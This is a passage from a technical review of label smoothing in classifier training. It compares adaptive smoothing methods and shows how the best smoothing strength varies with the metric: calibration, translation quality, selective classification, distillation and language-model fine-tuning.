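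The result counts against the view that small logits help in themselves, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the squeezing. The modified loss also nearly ignores confidently misclassified examples, which alone could explain its advantage. Its gradients are smaller too, so with the same training schedule, smaller steps could account for some of the difference.

The test also covers only one architecture on one dataset, and it omits weight decay, which most recipes include and which squeezes the logits by itself. Each figure is the lowest test error from any epoch, so all the figures are somewhat too low. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite on ImageNet, where the squeezing part of the penalty accounted for smoothing's entire gain in accuracy.

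### Unequal bias across inputs

A single strength has another cost, because it distorts some predictions much more than others. Li, Dasarathy and Berisha worked this out in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* by asking how much smoothing changes the Bayes error rate R(x), the best possible classifier's error rate on input x. In terms of α, smoothing raises it by

bias(x) = α[(K − 1)/K − R(x)]

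With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing raises the error rate implied by the target from 0 to 9% for an unambiguous input and from 30% to 36% for an input with a true rate of 30%. It doesn't change the rate for an input whose classes are all equally likely. The total bias weights each region by how much data it contains, so smoothing adds the most bias where the classes barely overlap and the data are dense, which in many image datasets means most of the data.

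Li and colleagues also prove that this bias changes the predicted probabilities but not which class gets the highest one. The bias can raise the test loss directly, but it affects accuracy only through how a real network learns from limited data.

Their remedy divides the training data into clusters of similar inputs and gives each cluster its own strength. The strengths minimise the total bias plus a penalty on how much they vary, while their average stays fixed. The solution simplifies to

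α_c = ᾱ + b(R_c − R̄)

where ᾱ is the average strength, R_c is the cluster's Bayes error rate, R̄ is the average rate, and b is a tuning constant. Clusters near the boundary between classes get more smoothing and clear-cut clusters get less. The average still has to come from a search, because minimising the bias alone would set every strength to zero.

Nobody knows the true Bayes error rates, so the method estimates a lower bound for each cluster. It connects the cluster's points by the shortest network of lines and counts the lines that join points from different classes. The estimates are poor in high dimensions, but the method mainly needs to rank the clusters correctly. It computes the estimates once, before training.

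The table compares the methods' average test errors, each at the strength that gave the lowest error. The image results come from MobileNet-v2 with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's inputs.

| Dataset | No smoothing | Best single strength | Best cluster strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two classes | 24.82% | 24.63% | 24.42% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.28% | 4.01% | 3.97% |
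| CIFAR-10 | 12.34% | 12.49% | 12.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.83% | 37.77% | 37.24% |

The gains over a single smoothing strength range from 0.04 to 0.53 points. On the image datasets, they are no larger than about the spread between runs. The comparison also favours the cluster method, because Li and colleagues tried several values of the tuning constant once each, picked the one with the lowest error, and then trained four more networks with it. On Higgs, a set of simulated particle collisions with a million training examples, the error fell from 23.0% to 22.8%.

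The synthetic data provided a more convincing test. Li and colleagues reversed the strengths, so that the clear-cut clusters got the most smoothing. In all fifteen settings, the average error was then higher than with no smoothing. At least on those data, it matters which inputs get more smoothing.

### A strength for each example

Leading models still use uniform smoothing, which Kudo attributes to its simplicity. But the unequal bias is a reason to vary the strength further, from one example to the next. To do this, Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a separate prior for each input. They argue that lowering average confidence isn't enough and that a network should also be more confident about typical examples than about ambiguous ones. They call the spread of these confidences "confidence diversity".

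Self-distillation provides such a spread in confidence by training a network on the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. As Zhang and Sabuncu softened the first network's predictions, the second network's accuracy rose with confidence diversity and levelled off when the diversity did. This is a correlation, because the softening changed several things at once.

Self-distillation means training twice, so they also designed a cheaper method called Beta smoothing:

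1. Keep a running average of the network's weights, and use it to rank the examples in each batch by confidence.
2. Draw one random number between 0 and 1 per example from a Beta distribution, which here favours values near 1, and sort the numbers.
3. Give the largest numbers to the most confident examples, and set each label's target to 0.4 plus 0.6 times its number.

When the average target is 0.85, the least confident tenth of examples get targets below about 0.68 and the most confident tenth get targets above about 0.98.

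Zhang and Sabuncu compared the methods on three image datasets with two kinds of network, keeping the average target at 0.85. Self-distillation was more accurate than ordinary smoothing in every test, and Beta smoothing was more accurate in all but one, a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Because the average amount of smoothing was the same, its variation between examples is a plausible cause of the gains. But they didn't tune any of the methods in the main comparison, so the results don't show that Beta smoothing beats the best constant α. NeurIPS accepted the paper, although the reviewers still had doubts about Beta smoothing's performance.

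### Learning the targets during training

Lu, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *LABO*, treat the choice of targets as an optimisation problem inside the training problem. They replace the uniform distribution with a separate distribution u for each example. The inner problem chooses u to minimise the smoothed loss plus β times the divergence KL(u‖uniform), and the outer problem trains the network's weights. Nested problems like this are usually expensive, but the inner one has an exact solution:

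u_k = f_k^(1/τ) / Σ_j f_j^(1/τ), where τ = β/α

The best distribution is the model's own prediction, softened by τ. LABO therefore needs no second network, and each training step takes about as long as with ordinary smoothing.

Substituting the solution back into the loss shows what the method does. For a given α, the objective equals, apart from a constant,

(1 − α) × ordinary cross-entropy − α(τ − 1) × H_(1/τ)(f)

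where H_(1/τ) is the Rényi entropy of order 1/τ, a close relative of ordinary entropy. LABO is thus a variant of the confidence penalty. At τ = 1 the penalty vanishes, and in the translation experiments τ was only 1.15 or 1.25.

Lu, Rashid and colleagues set the smoothing strength by a rule, α = 1 − H(f)/(2 ln K), rather than by optimisation. It runs from 0.5 for a uniform prediction to 1 for a certain one. If a ten-class model puts 0.99 on one class, α is 0.98 and the label has only 2% of the weight in the target. A confidently misclassified example then has little influence, much as under Yamasaki and Tanaka's modified loss. The inner problem minimises a training objective, not the loss on held-out data, so its solution is "optimal" only for that objective.

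The method did well in practice. These are average accuracies over five runs, with training time relative to no smoothing:

| Method | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 67.98% | 76.92% | 90.55% | 94.82% | 1.0× |
| Label smoothing | 68.69% | 77.67% | 90.82% | 95.02% | 1.0× |
| Beta smoothing | 70.45% | 77.83% | 90.89% | 94.87% | 1.4–1.6× |
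| LABO | 71.05% | 78.10% | 91.53% | 95.21% | 1.0× |
| Distillation from another network | 70.99% | 77.78% | 91.52% | 95.28% | 3.7–3.9× |

LABO beat ordinary smoothing by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Beta smoothing helped a lot in one column but made little difference or hurt in the others, which supports the reviewers' doubts.

On six translation tasks, LABO scored 0.4 to 0.7 BLEU points higher than ordinary smoothing with published training settings. In Meister and colleagues' translation experiments, tuning a constant α gained 0.3 to 1.0 points over α = 0.1, so much of LABO's advantage might disappear against a tuned constant. LABO also made the translation model far less confident. The probabilities of its chosen words clustered around 0.4, compared with 0.9 under ordinary smoothing.

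Chhabra and colleagues' Label Smoothing++ fixes the amount of smoothing and learns only how to distribute it. The labelled class always gets 0.9, and the other classes split the remaining 0.1 in proportions learned separately for each label. When the label is "dog", for instance, "cat" gets a large share. Ordinary cross-entropy would put the whole 0.1 on one or two classes, so the method swaps target and prediction in the loss when learning the proportions.

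With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Label Smoothing++ reached 79.33%, compared with 77.26% for ordinary smoothing, but the figure for ordinary smoothing appears to come from an earlier publication. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the shares with ordinary cross-entropy, which spoils them, accuracy was still 78.95%, so most of the two-point lead probably comes from differences in training rather than from the learned shares. On six other image datasets, where they trained the baselines themselves, Label Smoothing++ beat ordinary smoothing by 0.2 to 1.2 points, again with a fixed strength of 0.1.

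### Smoothing from uncertain weights

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, avoid choosing a rule. Variational learning trains a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting, and it minimises the average loss over that distribution plus a penalty for straying from a prior. For logistic regression, they proved that each gradient step is the same as an ordinary step with the label y replaced by y + ε, where

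ε = σ(average logit) − average of σ(logit)

Here σ turns a logit into a probability, as in the DPO loss. The adjustment is small when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1 and largest for examples fairly near the decision boundary. On MNIST, it was largest for oddly written digits.

In a simple case of this formula, variational learning applies negative smoothing to examples the model gets right and positive smoothing to those it gets wrong. Suppose the label is 1 and the logit has a variance of 1. If the logit's average is 2, the model is right, ε is +0.036, and the effective target is 1.036. If the average is −2, the model is wrong and the effective target is 0.964.

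Yang and colleagues compared IVON, a variational optimiser, with ordinary smoothing using a tuned α. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels moved to the next class, IVON was 9.1 points more accurate than the best constant strength. This is weak evidence about clean data because some of the training labels were wrong. IVON also adds noise to the weights and used a different learning-rate schedule, so the effective targets may account for only part of the gain. It has no α to tune, but it has other settings, including a starting value for the curvature estimate that can change accuracy by up to 10%.

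### Which examples should get more?

The published rules disagree about which examples need more smoothing.

Two methods from 2026 add to the disagreement. For recognising images from classes absent in training, *SmoothOperator* varies the smoothing strength between 0 and 2α according to how far an example's own class stands out from its strongest rival. It smooths easy, correctly classified examples more than difficult ones.

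Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, use the same range but allow both directions. Their method measures confidence by the size of the features in the network's last hidden layer, because softmax probabilities cluster near 1. A switch then classifies each example as overconfident or underconfident. Smoothing rises with feature size for overconfident examples and falls with it for underconfident ones. Bahavan and colleagues report that the method improves calibration and maintains accuracy. It adds one sensitivity setting, which they choose on validation data.

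| Method | What determines the strength | Examples that get more smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Overlap of classes in the cluster | Ambiguous |
| Beta smoothing | Confidence rank within the batch | Uncertain |
| LABO | Entropy of the prediction | Confident |
| *SmoothOperator* | Lead over the strongest rival class | Easy |
| Bahavan and colleagues | Size of the features and a switch | Depends on the switch |

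Which inputs should get more smoothing depends on the aim. For estimating the true probabilities, it should be the ambiguous inputs, because their true probabilities are closer to uniform and smoothing adds less bias. If the aim is to correct overconfidence, the most confident predictions should get more. Li and colleagues' results with reversed strengths favour the first view, but they come from synthetic data with only two useful input dimensions. LABO's results favour the second, although its targets differ from uniform smoothing in more than their strength. Testing each rule and its reverse on real images, with the same average strength and a tuned constant as the baseline, would give a clearer answer.

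## How the best strength depends on what is measured

The best amount of smoothing also depends on what the model is for. The best α can differ between test loss, accuracy and calibration. It can also differ when the classifier is used to flag uncertain predictions or to train another network.

The best smoothing strength can differ between measures, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a ten-class model is tested on photographs, half of them easy and half hard. It is 99.9% confident on the easy ones and right on 98% of them, but on the hard ones it is 90% confident and right on only 60%. Assume that it spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, and that smoothing's only effect is to move each probability a fraction α of the way towards 1/10. The calibration error in the table is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the two halves.

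| Smoothing strength (α) | Test loss | Calibration error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.023 | 0.160 | 21% |
| 0.02 | 0.978 | 0.143 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 0.935 | 0.145 | 21% |
| 0.14 | 0.930 | 0.147 | 21% |
| 0.30 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 21% |

Calibration error is lowest at α = 0.02 and test loss at α = 0.14. At α = 0.02 the easy half is already calibrated, and more smoothing adds slightly more error there than it removes from the hard half. Test loss keeps falling until α = 0.14 because confident mistakes on the hard half add so much to it.

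The test error never changes, because the classes stay in the same order. The easy photographs also keep a higher confidence than the hard ones, so the model is equally good at flagging likely mistakes at any α below 1. Real networks depart from both predictions, because smoothing also changes what they learn.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the test predictions into 15 or 20 bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A low value doesn't make a model useful. For example, a model that always gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 has no calibration error, so this measure alone isn't enough for choosing α.

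Temperature scaling is an alternative to label smoothing that divides a trained network's logits by one number, T, chosen on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The method takes little compute because it needs no retraining, and it never changes the predicted class.

Müller and colleagues compared the two methods in 2019, and Guo and colleagues later compared them on smaller datasets. The table gives the expected calibration errors. The first three rows are from the 2019 paper.

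| Data and network | Neither | Temperature scaling only | Label smoothing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.038 (α = 0.05) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.067 (α = 0.05) |
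| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.013 | 0.125 (α = 0.05) |

Smoothing reduced the calibration error in five of the six cases, but temperature scaling reduced it more in all six. The comparison slightly favors temperature scaling, because Müller and colleagues did not tune α extensively on ImageNet, and Guo and colleagues used one default value of α and appear to have chosen T on the test images. Still, choosing a single number on thousands of images leaves little room for overfitting, and a sweep over α takes far more compute than a sweep over T.

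Guo and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to their smoothed networks, but the errors were 0.019, 0.065 and 0.021, all higher than with temperature scaling alone. On STL-10 the best T for the smoothed network was 0.6, which means that even α = 0.05 had made it underconfident.

They blame the tighter clustering of features under smoothing. When the network misclassifies a test image, the image's features lie close to the centre of the wrong class, so the network makes the mistake with high confidence. A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 supports part of this account. After epoch 350 of an 800-epoch run, the features of misclassified images kept tightening around the wrong class, and both the average loss on those images and the calibration error rose. Calibration therefore depends on training length as well as on α.

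The CIFAR-100 result in the first row also tests a rule from the memorising theory: if a network were equally confident on all new images, its target confidence should equal its accuracy. The ResNet-56 was right about 72% of the time, so the rule gives α = 0.28, but α = 0.05 almost removed the calibration error. With an error of 0.024, the network's average confidence on held-out images was at most about 0.75, although its training target was 0.95.

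Müller and colleagues' plots of the features suggest why. The training images form tight clusters, but the held-out images spread from the clusters towards the centre, where confidence is lower. A network is already less confident on unfamiliar images, so it needs less smoothing than the rule implies. The rule is more useful as a rough upper limit. In the example with easy and hard photographs, it gives 0.23, which is higher than the best strength for either test loss or calibration.

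### Translation quality and perplexity

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues reported the best-known conflict between measures in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer. In their English-to-German model, smoothing with α = 0.1 improved the BLEU score but worsened the perplexity.

That change in perplexity is an increase in loss of 0.052 nats per token. Moving every probability a tenth of the way towards uniform would raise the loss by up to 0.105 nats per token, so the lower confidence is more than enough to explain the increase. BLEU depends only on the words in the finished translation, which can improve while the probabilities get worse.

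Müller and colleagues tested whether better calibration explains the smoothed model's higher BLEU score. It plausibly might, because translation models use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones, so the probabilities affect which words are chosen. Raising the temperature of the unsmoothed model (α = 0) reduced its calibration error and slightly improved its BLEU score, but never to the level of the smoothed model (α = 0.1). The unsmoothed model also had the lower test loss at every temperature they tried, so the better smoothing strength for this task depended on whether loss or BLEU was measured.

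Smoothing can also affect the length of translations. At α = 0.1, a model that matches its targets gives even a fully predictable word a probability of only about 0.9, so each word adds at least 0.105 to the translation's total loss, or at least 2.1 over 20 words. A search that compares totals will therefore favor shorter translations unless it corrects for length. The best correction is likely to change with α, so it makes sense to tune the two together.

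### Rejecting uncertain cases

A hospital might let a classifier handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a doctor. This is selective classification, and it is usually measured by the error rate among the cases the model keeps. It works best when mistakes have lower confidence than correct predictions. This ranking can get worse even when calibration and overall accuracy both improve.

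*Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* (Xia et al., 2024) compared smoothing strengths α of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Errors among the most confident predictions became more common as α rose, so zero was the best of the four strengths for selective classification.

Their explanation starts from the gradient on the largest logit. When the prediction is right, the largest logit belongs to the labelled class, and the smoothing penalty pushes it down with a force of α(1 − 1/K). When the prediction is wrong, the penalty pushes the largest logit up by α/K. If the model is right on a certain kind of input with probability π, the average downward push is

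α(π − 1/K)

With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing pushes confidence down by 0.085 where the model is right 95% of the time and by 0.04 where it is right half the time. It therefore lowers confidence most on the predictions that are most likely to be right.

An unequal push alone does not change the ranking. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the top probability is (1 − α)θ + α/K, where θ is the true probability of that class, so the inputs stay in the same order. But smoothing brings the most certain inputs much closer together. Suppose there are two classes, and the top class has a true probability of 0.999 for one input and 0.95 for another. Their logit gaps differ by 3.96 without smoothing, but by only 0.67 at α = 0.1. For inputs with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the difference falls only from 0.44 to 0.39. A real network's logits contain some random error, and the same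 amount of error will swap the first pair far more often with smoothing than without it. That would fit the finding that the damage shows up among the most confident predictions.

Xia and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance with logit normalization, which divides each input's logits by a measure of their overall size before using the largest one as the confidence score. This works on a network already trained with smoothing. Temperature scaling is no substitute because it divides every input's logits by the same number, which can't change how inputs rank by confidence when there are only two classes.

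Another option is label relaxation, which doesn't penalize high confidence. It assigns zero loss to any prediction that gives the wrong classes a total probability of at most α. With α = 0.1, a network can be 99% sure of an easy example without being pulled back towards 90%. This should preserve more of the ranking. The *probly* benchmark includes both label relaxation and label smoothing, but it fixes the setting at 0.1 for both, so its results don't show which value is best.

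### Teaching another network

In distillation, the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes give the student information that the labels lack. For example, a teacher might give one photograph of a dog a small probability of "cat" and another a small probability of "horse". But a teacher that matches its smoothed targets exactly gives every wrong class the same probability, α/K. Its student would get the same targets as in ordinary label smoothing, so there would be no reason to train a teacher.

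Müller and colleagues first noticed on MNIST that a more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student. A teacher trained with one-hot targets and dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%. Removing dropout may have contributed to the student's higher error.

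Their CIFAR-10 experiment is cleaner. They trained ResNet-56 teachers with smoothing strengths α from 0 to 0.75 and used them to teach a smaller network, AlexNet. The teachers became more accurate as α rose to 0.6. But the students of smoothed teachers did no better than an AlexNet trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse. Students of the unsmoothed teacher beat that directly trained AlexNet at every temperature used to soften the teacher's outputs. The best strength was therefore about 0.6 for the teacher's own accuracy and 0 for teaching.

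They also estimated how much information the teacher's logits contained about which training image produced them, using 600 images from two classes. Identifying the exact image would take ln 600, or 6.4 nats, and identifying only its class would take ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, until it was slightly above 0.69 and the logits contained little information beyond the class.

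This argument holds only if the teacher fits its training labels almost perfectly. Müller and colleagues note that a translation model predicts only about 80% of its training tokens correctly, so a student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. They left open which kind of teacher would be better for translation. Noisy labels can also reverse the result. In Lukasik and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 with noisy labels, smoothing the teacher helped the student.

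### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Instruction tuning tends to make language models overconfident. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing, and measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. These are the expected calibration errors on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge:

| Instruction data | Mistral-7B, α = 0 | Mistral-7B, α = 0.1 | Llama 3 8B, α = 0 | Llama 3 8B, α = 0.1 | Gemma 2 2B, α = 0 | Gemma 2 2B, α = 0.1 |
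|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing reduced the calibration error in all nine comparisons, often by more than two thirds. Accuracy rose or fell by at most about one percentage point. Huang and colleagues also tried strengths of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, but their table includes only 0 and 0.1, so it doesn't show which strength is best. The table also omits temperature scaling, which did better than smoothing in the earlier image and translation experiments.

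Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker benefit in the smaller Llama 3 models to a small hidden size, D (the number of features passed to the final layer), combined with a large vocabulary of V tokens. If ρ is a limit on the scale of the features and the final weights, the largest possible logit gap is about ρ√D. The highest probability the model can give any token is then about

1/(1 + V e^(−ρ√D))

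A model that can't become very confident has little overconfidence to correct, and smoothing can't fix underconfidence.

How well this explains the results depends heavily on ρ. With a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of 2,304, as in Gemma 2 2B, the highest possible probability is 0.39 if ρ is 0.25 but 0.99999 if ρ is 0.5, which would be no limit in practice. Gemma 2 2B also fits the theory poorly. It has a very large vocabulary and a small hidden size, but it was by far the most overconfident model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its soft cap on the logits, but a cap makes large logits smaller, so it is hard to see how it would allow more confidence. Their simpler claim, that smoothing improves calibration only if the fine-tuned model is overconfident without it, is more convincing.

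Smoothing can increase memory use at this scale, because the loss needs the logits of the whole vocabulary. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's vocabulary, PyTorch's compiled loss used 16,000 MB of memory with smoothing and 8,000 MB without. Huang and colleagues wrote a routine that needs about 1,200 MB in either case.

For a pretrained model, accuracy on classes outside the fine-tuning data may matter more than calibration. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Training-based Label Smoothing Enhances Prompt Generalization*, adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training only a short prompt. They trained on some ImageNet classes and tested on the others. Ordinary smoothing slightly reduced accuracy on the new classes throughout training. They suggest that soft targets are inconsistent with CLIP's original training, which used one-hot targets.

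Their remedy is to use smoothed targets only in every m-th epoch and one-hot targets in the rest, which improved accuracy on the new classes. But averaged over a cycle, the targets are the same as with constant smoothing at strength α/m, and their convergence bound is the same too. Neither argument shows that alternating is better than choosing a smaller α.

### How flat the minimum is

Published sweeps suggest that accuracy depends only weakly on α over a wide range. The table lists several sweeps run on clean labels, including some from earlier sections.

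| Source | Data and network | Strengths compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0 to 0.75 | Accuracy rises up to 0.6 |
| Müller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0 to 0.75 | Accuracy falls slightly |
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0 to almost 1 | Test error nearly flat from 0.02 to 0.8 |
| Yamasaki and Tanaka | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0 to 0.8 | Best at 0.4, by 0.16 points |
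| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | −6 to 0.8 | About 1.5 points better than none at both 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Meister and colleagues | IWSLT'14 translation | 0, 0.1 and a tuned value | 1.2 BLEU points better at 0.1, and 0.3 more at 0.33 |

Five of the six rows use CIFAR-10, alone or with another dataset, yet the best strength ranges from 0 to about 0.6. The first two rows come from the same paper, and their results may differ partly because of weight decay. Müller and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.04 in AlexNet's last two hidden layers but only 0.0001 in the ResNet. In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, weight decay and smoothing add up, so a network with more weight decay needs less smoothing. AlexNet is also smaller and less accurate, so weight decay is only one possible reason for the difference.

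Small differences in accuracy are hard to separate from the variation between training runs. In Müller and colleagues' results, smoothing with α = 0.1 changed AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8 ± 0.2% to 86.7 ± 0.3%, and a ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.1 ± 0.3% to 72.7 ± 0.3%. The ResNet-56 difference may be real, but the AlexNet difference is well within the variation between runs.

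Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and five strengths are equally good. If a researcher trains one network at each strength, the best of the five will beat their average by about 0.35 points through luck alone, which is as large as many published gains. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.2 points would take about 35 runs per strength.

Few recent papers test a range of smoothing strengths. *SCALE* (2026), which calibrates image classifiers with synthetic labels for how much annotators would agree, uses ten random seeds and paired significance tests. But its ordinary label-smoothing baseline, like *probly*'s, has a fixed strength of 0.1. A method that beats smoothing at 0.1 might not beat it at a tuned strength.

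Calibration and test loss are more sensitive to α than accuracy is, because smoothing acts on them directly. On STL-10, α = 0.05 was already too high for good calibration, although test error was nearly flat up to α = 0.8 on the datasets in Guo and colleagues' sweep. A strength chosen for accuracy can therefore be far from the best one for calibration or test loss.

### Choosing a strength

A sensible procedure follows from these results.

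1. **Fix the metric first.** Use test loss if the probabilities feed into later decisions and accuracy if only the top choice matters. If the model will pass on uncertain cases, measure the error among the cases it keeps. If it will teach another network, measure the student's accuracy.
2. **Use held-out labels that match deployment.** If the training labels are noisy but the model's real task is to find the true class, have experts relabel a validation set. Noisy validation labels would favour too much smoothing in a memorising network. Keep a separate test set for the final result.
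3. **Score every strength with the ordinary loss.** Smoothed losses at different strengths are not comparable, because the lowest possible value rises with α.
4. **Sweep widely and include 0.** A grid of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 covers the useful positive range. Run all of it, because test error can have two minima when labels are noisy. Negative strengths are worth trying only with noisy labels, and preferably after a period of ordinary training.
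5. **Vary weight decay and training length too.** Both can do some of the work of smoothing. Try at least two values of each with α = 0 and with the best positive strength, since the best α under one recipe may be wrong for another.
6. **Repeat the leading settings with several seeds.** Use the same seeds for each strength and compare the results in pairs. If two strengths are indistinguishable, prefer the smaller one, which is less likely to harm ranking, transfer to new tasks or distillation.
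7. **Compare the winner with temperature scaling.** Take the network trained at α = 0, choose T on held-out data, and measure both models on the same test set. If calibration was the only reason for smoothing, temperature scaling will often be enough. Fitting T to the smoothed network is also a useful check, because a value well below 1 means that α is too high for calibration.

The theories can be used to choose where to concentrate the sweep. In the table, ρ is the noise rate, n is the number of labels per input, and A is the best number of imaginary labels from the single-photograph calculation.

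| Situation | Starting guess for α | Example with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, aiming for low test loss or calibration error | No more than K/(K − 1) × the validation error at α = 0 | At most 0.06 for a 5% error |
| Noisy labels that the network memorises | Kρ/(K − 1) | 0.11 at 10% noise |
| Noisy labels that the model averages over many similar inputs | −Kρ/(K − 1 − Kρ) | −0.13 at 10% noise |
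| Several labels per input, where disagreement is real | A/(n + A) | 0.11 for ten labels and A = 1.25 |
| Clean labels, aiming for accuracy | Any small positive value, since linear theory predicts a plateau | 0.05 or 0.1 |
| Rejecting uncertain cases, or teaching with clean labels | 0, from experiments rather than theory | 0 |

How often a network reproduces the wrong labels in its own training set shows whether it memorises noisy labels or averages them. Measuring this takes only a few minutes if experts have already relabelled a few hundred training examples. A network that repeats nearly all the mistakes should be trained with a positive strength, while one that repeats few may do better at zero or below. But Lukasik and colleagues' networks repeated few of the mistakes and still gained accuracy from positive smoothing, so the sweep should include both negative and positive strengths whenever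 the labels are noisy.
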